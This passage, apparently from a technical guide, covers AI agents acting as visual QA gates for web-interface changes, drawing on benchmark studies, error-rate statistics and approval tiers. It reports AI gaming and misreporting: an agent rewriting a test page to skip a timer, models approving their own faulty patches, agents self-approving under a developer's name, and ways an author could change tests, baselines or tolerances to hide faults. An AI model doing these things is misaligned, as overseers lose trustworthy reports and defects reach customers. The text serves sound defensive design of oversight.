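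Code review rejected every clean application, so its verdict carried almost no information. But it seems to have found slightly more of the known bugs in faulty applications than the browser scripts did, probably because it reported so many suspected bugs that some were real. Its reports scored 10.60 out of 100 for correctness, compared with 38.30 for the scripts. A gate could have the agent look for suspected bugs in the code, then count only those it reproduces in the browser. This would address the main weakness of code review, though CATTest doesn't test the combination.

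Scripts also let an agent change the page it is testing. GPT-5.5 tested a space-shooter game in which a boss appears after two minutes of play. Instead of waiting, it rewrote the page to expose the game's internal variables, moved the timer forward, and reached the boss in under a second. It found two bugs this way, one in the scoring and one that let bullets survive into the next round. This is a clever way to find bugs, but the altered page is not the build the team will release. A gate should therefore reproduce any such finding on the unaltered preview, and should never accept a pass that relies on an altered page.

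### Single screens without a baseline

CATTest reveals little about purely visual faults. Its annotators removed small misalignments from the applications because people disagreed about them, and it doesn't score visual style or accessibility. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers many of these faults and tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

The researchers' main test has 2,765 phone screenshots. The model gets one screenshot at a time, with no baseline and no description of what the screen is for, and must draw a box around anything wrong. The 607 clean screenshots include 120 from real products and 487 generated by an AI model. The other 2,158 have one fault each, which the researchers added by changing the page's code.

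There are 920 general faults, which would be wrong in any design, such as text that runs off the screen. The other 1,238 are consistency faults, where one element doesn't match the rest of its page, such as a square-cornered button among round ones. A model gets credit only if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area.

| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Consistency faults found | Reported faults that were correct |
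|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% |

The first five are general-purpose models from large companies. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults among them, but mainly because it flagged almost everything. Gemini 4 Argon flagged the fewest screens, but these still included about 22 of the 120 clean real ones, a false-alarm rate of 18%. At that rate, a gate that judged all 360 of the shop's screenshots would produce about 65 false reports per run. The fixed comparison avoids most of these by removing the 346 unchanged screenshots before any reach the model.

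Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the false alarms. One of the researchers checked 481 items by hand and found that 85 had the wrong label, but leaving out those 85 changed no model's overall score by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 138 pages, giving models more thinking time than usual didn't clearly improve their scores, which differed by up to 0.08 between two runs of the same model at the same setting.

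The models did worst on icons, finding only 5–19% of those that came from another company's design system. Most of these icons look normal on the page. The researchers examined 62 of them closely, and 43 were recognisable as wrong only to someone who knew the company's design rules. Four of the five general-purpose models found none of the 43, and Claude Opus 5.5 found three. A gate with a baseline has an easier task, because the diff shows that the icon has changed even if it looks normal.

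A baseline would probably also help with spacing. In a separate test of text layout, the models detected 86–100% of words broken in the middle, but Gemini 4 Argon detected only 17% of labels whose letters touched, and gpt-6.1-sol only 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 73%, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages. When every label on a page had the same wide spacing, which was a legitimate style under the test's rules, the three models flagged 56–96% of the pages.

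### A small model trained for the task

Sun and colleagues built ProofJudge, in the last row of the table, by training a small open model on about 11,400 images, including many clean pages so that it would learn when to report nothing. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Gemini 4 Argon.

The model's low false-alarm rate depends heavily on a confidence threshold chosen on separate validation screens. Without the threshold, the model flags 25% of clean real screens and 58% of clean generated ones. A team could set a similar threshold for any model that gives a usable measure of confidence, though a stricter threshold also discards true findings.

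ProofJudge had an advantage in this test because the same software made the faults in its training pages and in the test pages. It did less well on an older collection of 600 real Android screens, half of which have display problems such as missing images or overlapping text. In that test, the model only has to decide whether something is wrong with each screen. ProofJudge caught 71% of the faulty screens and flagged 25% of the normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon caught 96% and flagged 28%. The other three general-purpose models tested caught 99–100%, but flagged 53–64% of the normal screens.

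General-purpose models are thus far better at catching faults on the Android screens than on the main test, partly because the Android faults are coarser and partly because the models don't have to locate them. CATTest shows the same gap between judging whether a screen has a fault and finding that fault.

ProofJudge is cheap enough to use as a first filter that sends only suspicious screens to a larger model. With gpt-6.1-sol as the larger model, this cut the false alarm rate on clean real screens from 38% to 1%. But it also cut the share of faults found from 37% to 28%, because the larger model never saw the screens that ProofJudge let through. That may suit a designer who wants fewer interruptions, but in a gate that approves changes on its own, the filter would let through some faulty changes that the larger model would have blocked.

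### Wrong findings and automatic repair

Some teams pass the gate's findings directly back to the coding agent, so Sun and colleagues also measured how this affects the repair. They used 85 pages with one inconsistent element each and 40 clean pages. The repair agent, gpt-6.1-sol, received each page's code and screenshot.

When the model making the repairs was given a correct description of the fault, it repaired 95% of the faulty pages and damaged none of the clean ones. When it was given Gemini 4 Argon's findings and told to fix only the reported problems that were real, it repaired 55% of the faulty pages and altered 15% of the clean ones. When it was given no findings and asked to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page, it repaired 95% of the faulty pages and altered 12% of the clean ones.

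So the critic's findings made the repairs worse than no findings. Much of this is because the coding agent was told to leave everything else alone, so a wrong finding kept it from fixing the real fault. These repairs were easy because the correct value appeared elsewhere on the same page. A price hidden behind a banner might be harder to repair. Still, a team that runs a repair loop should let the coding agent inspect the page itself, and should compare the repaired screenshots with the original baseline in case the repair has changed something else.

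### Comparing two images

In *XBIDetective*, Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested a task that looks more like a baseline comparison. Their tool opens the same website in Firefox and Chrome and gives both screenshots to a vision-language model. Several of the researchers work at Mozilla, which makes Firefox and wants to know when a website looks wrong in it. The test set was 1,052 websites from bug reports.

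The most useful part of the method is how it handles content that changes by itself. The tool takes five screenshots of each site, one second apart in the researchers' example, and overlays them so that moving content looks different from still content. The model then looks for advertisements, next for moving elements such as videos and carousels, and finally for differences between the browsers, ignoring what it has already identified. Overlaying the screenshots might have prevented the mistake with the countdown cards, since digits that are doubled in all five can't be in the middle of a flip.

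A fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 79% at identifying real differences. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and precision in another. If it is precision, about one in five reported differences was false, and the figure doesn't measure how many real differences the model missed. In a larger run on 1,695 websites, the tool handled changing advertisements well but did poorly with pop-ups and content that changed on every reload.

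Telling a model to ignore advertisements carries the same risk as masking part of a screenshot. When the further-trained model reported an advertisement, it was wrong a third of the time. In the shop, it could easily mistake the account sign-up banner for an advertisement and then ignore the element that hides the order total.

Grewal and colleagues also study an easier task than approving interface changes. A site should look much the same in both browsers, so nearly every lasting difference is unwanted, whereas some differences in a pull request are the purpose of the change.

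### Checking exact expectations

Models do much better when somebody has written down exactly what should happen. *WebTestPilot*, described earlier, turns the page into symbols that ordinary software can check. Its developers tested it on 100 written requirements for four established web applications, injecting one bug for each requirement, such as a missing button, wrong data or a click with no effect. The system detected 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its reports were correct. PinATA, an earlier agent for the same job, found 69% of the bugs, and only 26% of its reports were correct.

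The symbols address a weakness. In a small trial, the researchers showed five models a screenshot of a shopping cart and asked each one ten times whether it contained only one item. The models gave seven different answers in all.

But the 96% doesn't show how well a visual gate would work, because the researchers deliberately left out purely cosmetic bugs, including layout and positioning problems. The requirements also gave far more guidance than a request such as "Add a discount-code field to the checkout page." Each one listed the actions and the expected results, and every injected bug lay on a path that a requirement described.

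The system is also sensitive to how the requirements are written. When the researchers shortened them, rewrote them in another style or removed a tenth of the sentences, the share of tests that the system completed correctly fell from 100% to 70%. A team that wants good results has to write proper acceptance criteria for its important screens, even though a QA agent was supposed to save it that work.

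Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *WebTestPilot* caught 22 of 23 real bugs recreated from public reports. It also found eight bugs in a warehouse system that China Mobile was still building, in a run of 56 tests that took about 33 minutes. Five of the eight were data problems, such as a dropdown that offered warehouses that didn't exist. The case study shows that *WebTestPilot* is useful to testers, but it gives no count of false alarms, so it doesn't show that the tool could safely block or release changes.

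### Agents that work around defects

An agent can encounter a defect while operating a page and still fail to report it. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 143 navigation tasks in 12 Android applications. Each task leads the agent through one of 26 real defects. They told the agents to watch for anything unexpected while working.

The best ordinary agent reported the defect in about 17% of the tasks. Developers train such agents to finish tasks, so when a button doesn't respond, the agent tries another route. If it detects a failure, it often attributes it to clicking in the wrong place. These habits are useful when an agent is booking a table or filling in a form, but they lead it to leave defects unreported when it is testing an interface.

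Gao and colleagues divided the work among several models. One plans the route and adds small experiments, such as submitting an empty search, and another carries out the clicks. A third checks the result of each action and stops the run when something unexpected happens, and a fourth examines the history to determine whether the agent or the application caused it. With the clicking model unchanged, this raised the share of defects reported from 17% to 28% in a single run, and to 48% when counting defects reported in at least one of three runs.

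The figures are of limited use for assessing an approval gate. Most of the agents were small, some parts of the system used GPT-4o, which is now old, and the tasks left out layout faults. Every task contained a defect, so the results also don't measure how often the system would block a sound application. The system did report pages as broken when they only took six or seven seconds to load.

The division of labour is still worth copying. If the shop's agent closed the account banner during a purchase, a separate model could review the recording to find out why. A newer model won't necessarily remove the need for this review, since Claude Opus 4.7 similarly excused what it saw with the countdown cards.

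### How close these tests come to a release gate

Each of the five tests covers part of what the shop's QA agent does, but none gives a model all the agent's inputs: a baseline, a new screenshot, the diff and the purpose of the change.

| Study | What the model works with | What a gate would also need | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Live web application and feature document | Baselines; judgement of visual style | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
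| Sun and colleagues | One phone screenshot | Baselines; purpose of the change; interaction | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Grewal and colleagues | One website in two browsers | An earlier version; purpose of the change | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| *WebTestPilot* | Live web application and detailed requirements | Layout faults; builds with no bug | GPT-4.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Live Android application and a navigation task | Layout faults; tasks with no defect | MAI-UI, Qwen3-VL-Plus |

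Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in the last column except the two that Sun and colleagues tested. This matters most for CATTest, where GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.4 at finding bugs, so current models may well do better than 41%. But false alarms may persist, because the newest models flagged many clean screens in ScreenProof.

A baseline should make a QA agent more accurate than these tests suggest, because it narrows the search to what has changed. The statement of purpose could help by telling the agent which changes to expect, but it could also give the agent a reason to excuse a fault that comes with an expected change, such as the total that is hidden when the discount field appears. A test for that error would need pairs of screenshots that show the promised change and a fault elsewhere, mixed with pairs in which nothing has broken. Until a team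 has run such a test on its own pages, it has little basis for letting the agent approve checkout changes by itself.

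## Measuring the gate and deciding what it may approve alone

Before giving a gate any authority, a team can measure how often it errs. The team can run the gate on ordinary changes to see what share of the sound ones it would block, and on changes with known defects to see what share it would pass. From those two rates and a few costs, the team can work out which changes still need a person's approval.

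### Running the gate silently beside human review

For a trial period, the gate runs on every pull request, but its check isn't required for merging and reviewers don't see its verdicts. If they did, they might skim the changes it had passed, and the team would no longer have independent reviews to compare with the gate's verdicts.

The team then compares the agent's verdicts with the person's. Disagreements need a second look, because the person may have been wrong. Agreements need some checking too, because both may have approved a defective change. The team can inspect a random sample of the changes that both approved and wait a few weeks for bug reports about the rest.

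A silent run gives a good estimate of the false-block rate but a poor one of the false-pass rate. Suppose the team handles 500 interface changes during the trial and 5% are defective. The 475 clean changes would let the team estimate a false-block rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. But a gate that caught all 25 defective changes could still pass 11% of defective changes in the long run. Collecting several hundred natural defects could take years, so the team has to supply some itself.

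### Building the test set

Escaped defects, the faults that reached customers, are the best test cases to start with. The team rebuilds the version of the page that had each fault and runs the gate on it. These faults are real, and human reviewers missed them, so every catch is evidence that the gate can find faults that reviewers miss. Gao and colleagues collected the defects for their benchmark in a similar way, from public issues on GitHub. But a young product may have only a few dozen escaped defects.

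A team with too few real defects to measure the gate can plant more. To keep its planted defects realistic, *WebTestPilot* reviewed a random tenth of 2,043 closed bug reports and sorted the faults into missing elements, wrong data, actions with no effect and failed navigation. A team can do the same with its own bug tracker. A visual gate also needs to be tested on layout faults, which that study left out. *GUI Testing Arena* (2024) lists several, including overlapping elements and inconsistent sizes. *GUIPilot* (2025) plants defects by deleting, adding or swapping about 5% of the elements on a screen, which is easy to automate.

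The shop's set might include the following faults:

| Defect type | Less serious example | More serious example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing element | A photo caption disappears | The order total disappears |
| Overlap | A "new" badge covers part of a photo | The account banner covers the order total |
| Wrong data | A review shows the wrong date | The page subtracts a discount twice |
| Action with no effect | "Sort by price" does nothing | "Remove item" does nothing |
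| Failed navigation | A help link opens the home page | The payment page returns to the basket |
| Wrong size or state | One button is larger than its neighbours | A consent box is ticked in advance |

The team should report results separately by severity, because a gate that caught every missing caption but overlooked half the missing totals could still have a respectable average.

Testing a gate with planted defects can overstate how well it catches real ones. The best evidence comes from a related task, AI review of chip-design code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 42 designs with two kinds of bug. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other AI models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs that software had inserted by changing a single operation. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit inside code that was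 generated to look right, whereas an inserted bug stands out as one odd token. The same may be true of interfaces, so a team should save the faults its coding agents make and use them to test the gate. Each test change should also include something its description promises, such as a working discount field, to check whether the gate approves a faulty change because the promised feature works.

Somebody also has to check that each planted defect actually causes a fault. *EduPluginBench* (2026) counts a defect only after an independent check confirms that the intended fault took effect and that the results of unrelated checks have not changed. In Mahmud's first version, 6 of the 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

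The set also needs many clean changes, including intended redesigns. *RippleGUItester* (2026) describes a tester that is told to treat any difference not mentioned in the stated purpose as a potential bug. That is a sensible default, but a gate with such instructions might block a redesign with a one-line description, because most of the differences would go unmentioned.

Finally, the team should hold back part of the set while it adjusts the agent's instructions. O'Connell (2025), in *How Machine Learning Transforms Visual Validation in Game Development*, describes a video game gate built on a trained image classifier, which his team tested on screenshots not used for training or tuning. A QA agent needs the same precaution because, if developers rewrite its instructions until it catches every planted defect, its score on those defects is weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones.

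### Scoring, repeating and retesting

The verdict and the finding need separate scores, since a model can notice a defect and still approve the change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of code review, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. A gate with this problem needs a stricter rule for turning findings into verdicts, and better vision wouldn't fix it. A model can also flag a faulty design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B marked 74% of Mahmud's faulty designs as buggy but gave the right reason for only 41%.

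Each test change should go through the gate several times. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of written answers ten times each, with the model versions fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The main model's flips came from a minority of items, on which its verdict changed about 40% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. A team should record what share of its test changes ever receive different verdicts, because an overall flip rate can hide a few changes whose verdicts are nearly random.

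Even occasional wrong passes matter because authors can retry. If a defective page passes 30% of the time, an author who runs the check up to three times has a 66% chance of getting a pass. A coding agent that pushes small commits until the check succeeds would exploit this without trying to cheat. A block should therefore stand until the relevant screenshots change or a person overrules it.

Running a model several times on the same design measures how inconsistent it is but doesn't correct mistakes it makes every time. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because 93–94% of the designs received five identical answers. Running the gate five times on 60 planted defects also isn't equivalent to testing it on 300 defects.

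The team should rerun the whole test after any change of model or prompt. Even a prompt edit that looks harmless needs testing, because nobody can reliably predict whether it will raise or lower accuracy. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt told it to trace the logic and give its reason before its verdict. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more. The test should also be ready to run at short notice. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison because the provider withdrew the older model during the study.

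### What the error rates mean when most changes are sound

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 changes, of which 5% are defective. Its error rates match those of Claude Opus 4.7 in the CATTest study by Hong and colleagues, with a false-pass rate of 6.3% and a false-block rate of 52%. This example is only an illustration, because those rates come from whole applications, not pull requests.

| | Gate passes | Gate blocks | Total |
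|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Clean changes | 454 | 496 | 950 |
| Total | 457 | 543 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of the 457 changes that pass this gate are defective, or 0.7%, compared with 5% of all changes before the check. A block is weak evidence of a defect, since only 47 of the 543 blocked changes are defective, about 9%. The corresponding figure in CATTest was 86%, but most of the applications there were faulty.

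If nine out of ten blocks are wrong, developers will start to override the gate. If they overrode half of its blocks without looking, about 23 defective changes would be released, far more than the 3 the gate missed. Reducing false blocks therefore also helps keep defects from being released. With a false-block rate of 5%, the gate would block about 48 clean changes, and half of its blocks would be right.

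Mahmud's results show the same effect. On a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty designs, reviewers across all 12 models wrongly rejected correct designs 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. If only 5% of the designs had been faulty, the same error rates would have produced about 105 false rejections for every missed bug.

### How many defects the test needs

A false-pass rate of 6.3% sounds precise, but it comes from five misses in 79 faulty applications. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

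(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 5/79 and n = 79, the interval runs from about 2.7% to 14%. The false-block rate is even less certain, with an interval of about 33% to 71%, because it was measured on only 23 clean applications.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that a gate catches every defect. If the true false-pass rate is p, the chance of catching all n planted defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% as long as p is no higher than roughly 3/n, so a gate that catches all 60 planted defects may still miss nearly 5% of such defects. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 planted defects with no misses, or about 475 with one miss.

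These figures assume that the defects are independent, but five faults planted on the same page are not, because a gate that misunderstands the page may miss all of them. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of running an AI code reviewer. One found 22 of 24 planted defects and the other found 14. The difference looked statistically significant (p = 0.017) until Kwon accounted for several defects belonging to the same case, which raised the p-value to 0.0625.

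Survey statisticians use a correction for this. If each page has m defects and results on the same page have a correlation of r, n defects provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If the shop plants 60 defects on 12 pages and the correlation is 0.3, they count as about 27. Even if the gate caught all 60, its false-pass rate could still be as high as about 10%. Planting one defect on each of many pages would provide more information for the same effort.

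The limit also applies only to the mix of defects the team tested. If 300 defects are split equally among the six types in the earlier table, each type has 50, and a gate that catches all 50 could still miss nearly 6% of defects of that type in use. Few teams can test 300 defects of every type, so the shop should concentrate on the faults that would cost it most, such as hidden or wrong totals.

### An expected-loss rule for authority

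The team can now compare the cost of a human review with the losses the review would prevent. For each class of change, it multiplies four quantities:

defect rate × false-pass rate × cost of an escaped defect × share of the gate's misses that a person would catch

If the result is greater than the cost of a review, a person should look at the change. Otherwise, the gate can approve it alone, unless the damage could be severe. The table applies the rule to two changes in the shop. All the inputs are assumptions except the false-pass rate, which comes from CATTest.

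| | Checkout change | Help-page text change |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | 5% | 1% |
| False-pass rate | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Cost of an escaped defect | $20,000 | $500 |
| Share a person would catch | 70% | 70% |
| Loss that a review prevents, on average | $44.10 | $0.22 |
| Cost of a review | $15 | $15 |
| Result | A person reviews | The gate approves alone |

A review of a checkout change pays for itself across the whole interval. It prevents about $19 of losses if the gate's false-pass rate is 2.7%, and $98 if the rate is 14%. A review would stop paying for itself only if the rate were below 2.1%. The gate would have to catch about 140 independent checkout defects without a miss to show that its rate is that low.

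The help-page result depends very little on the gate. Even without a gate, a human review would cost $15 per change and prevent only $3.50 of losses. Such changes are safe to automate because their faults are rare and cheap, so a team that starts with them learns little about whether the gate is accurate enough for other changes.

The share a person would catch is the easiest input to get wrong. It covers only defects that the gate missed, and those may be hard for people too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested code-review agents on real bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the merge. The best agent found 71.9% of the bugs, and the agent and the humans together found 82.1%. The humans therefore caught 36% of the bugs that the agent missed (10.2 of 28.1 percentage points), well below the 50% they caught overall. The 50% comes from how the researchers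 chose the bugs, so neither figure transfers directly to a shop's checkout. Using 36% instead of 70% lowers the benefit of reviewing the checkout change to about $23, which is still more than $15.

The cost of a review can also change the answer. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes that an author spends getting an average change through review. If an hour costs $90, the shop's $15 pays for ten minutes. The shop should count only the time that looking at the page adds, because much of that hour goes on comments about the code, which people will make with or without the visual gate. Charging the full hour would make human review of the checkout change look like a waste.

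*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review in general no longer justifies its cost, because improving agents miss fewer of the defects a person would have caught, while a person's time costs as much as before. This reasoning is sound, and it means that two of the rule's four factors are shrinking. They have shrunk enough to justify dropping human review for the help page, but not for checkout at the assumed costs. The paper also calls agent reviews deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with Ayyagari's results.

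### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

A team could tell the QA agent what an escaped defect costs and let it decide accordingly. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four AI reviewers and 720 code patches, half of them faulty. They asked each reviewer how likely a patch was to fail. In some prompts, approving a faulty patch cost the same as rejecting a sound one; in others, it cost ten times as much.

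The stakes shouldn't affect the probability, since the evidence is the same, but the reported probabilities differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Ordinary variation between runs explains much of this difference, but three of the four reviewers' probabilities shifted by more than it could produce. Under the ten-to-one prompt, all four reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting every patch.

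Ordinary code can apply the costs instead. The standard rule is to reject a patch when its probability of failure is at least

cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false approval + cost of a false rejection)

At ten to one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. When code applied this threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, losses fell for all four reviewers. But the code approved almost nothing, and a more elaborate system that added a second model's score approved nothing. The estimates weren't good enough to identify patches with so little risk.

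The shop's ratio is much more extreme. A review costs $15 and saves $14,000 (70% of $20,000) if the gate has passed a defective checkout change. The gate should therefore approve alone only when the remaining probability of a defect is below about 0.1%. At CATTest's error rates, that probability is 0.7% after a pass, which is too high. The expected-loss rule is less strict because it includes the cost of reviewing every submitted change, although people need to review only those that the gate passes.

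### Approval tiers

The team groups changes into approval tiers because nobody will calculate an expected loss for every pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system of this kind that Meta has used for code. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

RADAR combines fixed rules, an AI reviewer and a separate model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. By default, a change by a human author qualifies only if its predicted risk is in the lowest 5%. The author can then release it immediately and have a person review it afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria need no human review. The cutoff is 20% for changes from most AI tools and up to 50% for changes made with approved instructions for routine tasks, such as removing unused code.

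Each set of instructions qualifies only after 60 days of merged changes with no incidents and few reversals. It also has a daily limit, so a sudden fault cannot spread through thousands of changes. Code subject to financial-reporting rules is excluded. As it gained experience, Meta also loosened a general risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%.

Developers reversed changes that RADAR approved a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so their record would look good even if the review did nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. The results therefore don't show that RADAR reviews better than people. They do show that a company can automate a large volume of low-risk approvals without an obvious rise in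 incidents.

For the shop, the tiers might look like this:

| Approval tier | Examples | Who approves | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Help-page wording, blog images | QA agent | Silent run with few false blocks; expected loss well below the cost of a review |
| Agent, with later checks | Product-page layout, search filters | QA agent; a person inspects a sample after release | At least 60 planted defects of this class with no serious miss; 60 days without a costly escape; a quick way to undo the change |
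| Agent and a person | Checkout layout, account pages | A person, after the agent passes the change | None, because every new class of change starts here |
| Named reviewer | Payment amounts, consent boxes, account deletion | The person responsible for that area, whatever the gate's verdict | No test result moves a change out of this tier |

The expected-loss rule alone might not justify the later checks in the second tier. Those checks test whether the estimates behind the rule were right, which matters most when humans have just stopped reviewing a class of changes.

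A change's tier should depend on the screens and files it affects, not on its title. The shop's discount-code change also altered the gift-card page, and an edit to help-page text might change a style that the checkout page shares. The pipeline detects which screenshots differ from their baselines, so it can assign the strictest tier that any of those screens requires. A change to a shared file should go to a person, because it can also affect screens that the pipeline doesn't capture.

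### When severity overrides the average

The named-reviewer tier is deliberately exempt from the expected-loss rule. Suppose one change in 10,000 leaves a consent box pre-ticked, which signs customers up for something they didn't choose, and the refunds and penalties cost $2 million. With a false-pass rate of 6.3% and a 70% chance that a person would notice, a review prevents an average loss of $8.82. That is less than the $15 a review costs, so under the rule the gate could approve the change alone.

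That answer is fragile. If the false-pass rate is 14%, the top of its interval, the same calculation gives $19.60 and favours a review. The defect rate is mostly a guess, because a team that has never had such a fault cannot tell whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in 2,000. Even with exact numbers, an average treats one $2 million loss the same as 4,000 losses of $500. A small company that could absorb the $500 losses over several years might not survive the $2 million loss.

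The gate's mistakes may also come in groups. If it has learned to accept ticked boxes as normal, it will accept them on every form in the shop, and several expensive faults could escape in the same week. The cost estimate may leave out harm to customers that the company never pays for. All these rates describe accidental defects, so they are little guide to how the gate would handle an attacker who looks for the cases it gets wrong.

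## Keeping the author of a change from approving it

A team learns little from a measured error rate if the author of a change can also decide whether it is approved. Products already on sale allow this, and their records can make it look as though a person approved the change.

### Whose name the approval carries

In the workflow Bergé describes, the coding agent can approve its own change with a personal access token. Argos (2026) announced the commands for this in April. According to its *Review builds with AI agents*, Argos attributes the review to the token's owner and checks it against that user's permissions.

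Suppose a developer at the shop has a coding agent build the discount field and gives it such a token. If the agent approves the checkout with the hidden order total, the record will show the developer's name. Anyone who investigates later would reasonably assume a person had looked at the screenshots.

Argos's interface for AI agents rejects the project tokens that CI uses to upload screenshots, because they identify a project and not a user. But an agent running in CI can use a personal access token. Every approval is therefore recorded under a person's name, though that person may not have made the decision.

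Argos' instructions are more cautious than Bergé's article. They recommend asking the agent for a summary first, and the agent needs an explicit instruction before it submits a review. However, they don't require the token to belong to someone other than the change's author, so a team has to make that rule itself.

BrowserStack's plugin asks a person to confirm approvals, except for a fully clean build, which it approves by itself. It also acts with the developer's own username and access key. It can draft the statement of intent from the author's session or infer one from the code change in an existing pull request. In the second case, the gate may compare the code with a description of what the code does, so a mistake could pass as intended.

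### Self-review repairs but doesn't approve

Self-review is still useful. The coding agent already has the files and the purpose of the change in its context, so it can often fix a layout error, such as a misplaced price, before anyone else spends time on it.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review by a language model improved solutions to 116 programming problems. One model wrote each solution, and a reviewer read it without running it and returned either the same program or a revised one. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 21 and broke 6, which raised the share that worked from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 3 of its own solutions and broke 3, so its share stayed at 91.4% while the cost per problem rose from $0.23 to $0.39.

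Bergé compares an agent's inspection of its own diffs to a type checker, which catches certain mistakes while a programmer works. The comparison is good, and it also shows why self-review shouldn't count as approval, since teams don't release a change just because it passes type checking.

Models are also too lenient with work they have just produced. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge code changes and other actions both in the conversation where the model had produced them and in a new conversation that presented them as material from the user.

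One test had GPT-5 rate its own patches for real software projects. In a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response, and to 92% when it gave the rating one turn later. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which is especially harmful in a gate meant to block faulty patches. In another setting, judging its own work in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch.

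The bias came mainly from the patch's place in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Starting a new conversation largely avoids the bias, and Argos' instructions tell the user to do this for the review. In Bergé's workflow, the agent that wrote the code continues in the same conversation.

A team could easily overlook this bias when it tests its approval gate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no loss of accuracy when it judged GPT-5's patches presented as its own work. A test set of defects planted by other people would probably also fail to reveal the bias. To test a self-reviewing agent, the team has to let it write the changes it reviews.

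A new conversation doesn't make the model a different reviewer, however. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. On a measure that combines errors found with the accuracy of the reports, the model's reviews scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper has a single author and no peer review, and some of its session records are unverified. Still, it suggests that a new session makes a model less lenient without making it much better at finding errors.

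### Changing the measure instead of the page

An author whose change fails the gate can fix the page or change what the gate checks. Changing the gate is sometimes right, since an intended redesign needs new baselines and an unstable test needs fixing. But each kind of legitimate change to the gate can also hide a fault, as in these invented examples from the shop.

| What the author changes | A good reason | How it could hide the missing order total |
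|---|---|---|
| A test | The checkout has a new step | The author deletes the check that nothing covers the total |
| A baseline | The team has redesigned the page | The screenshot without the total becomes the reference |
| An ignored region | The banner's wording changes every week | The region grows until it includes the total |
| A tolerance | Letters look slightly different on another machine | A 1% tolerance allows about 3,290 changed pixels on a phone, and the total occupies 1,600 |
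| A test that repairs itself | A button has moved | The test finds another way to pay and never checks the total |
| The page's response to tests | Test orders must not charge a real card | The page displays the total correctly only for the test customer |

Some products let the coding agent do this. Argos offers instructions and commands with which an agent can investigate an unstable test and "silence a change it can't fix". This is useful when a carousel never stops moving, but an agent that fails to fix a real fault also has a reason to silence the change, and it can use the same command to do so.

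Self-repairing tests can hide a fault even if the author never decided to hide it. When a step fails because a button has moved or has a new label, the testing software looks for the closest match and rewrites the step. Suppose "Remove item" disappears from the shop's basket, and the software finds "Save for later", which also takes the product out of the basket. The software treats the missing button as a redesigned one, so the test passes even though customers can no longer remove an item without saving it.

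A gate should therefore show each repair as a proposed edit to the test, with the old step beside the new one. Until someone accepts the edit, that run is inconclusive, and the gate should escalate it.

### How often coding agents satisfy tests without doing the task

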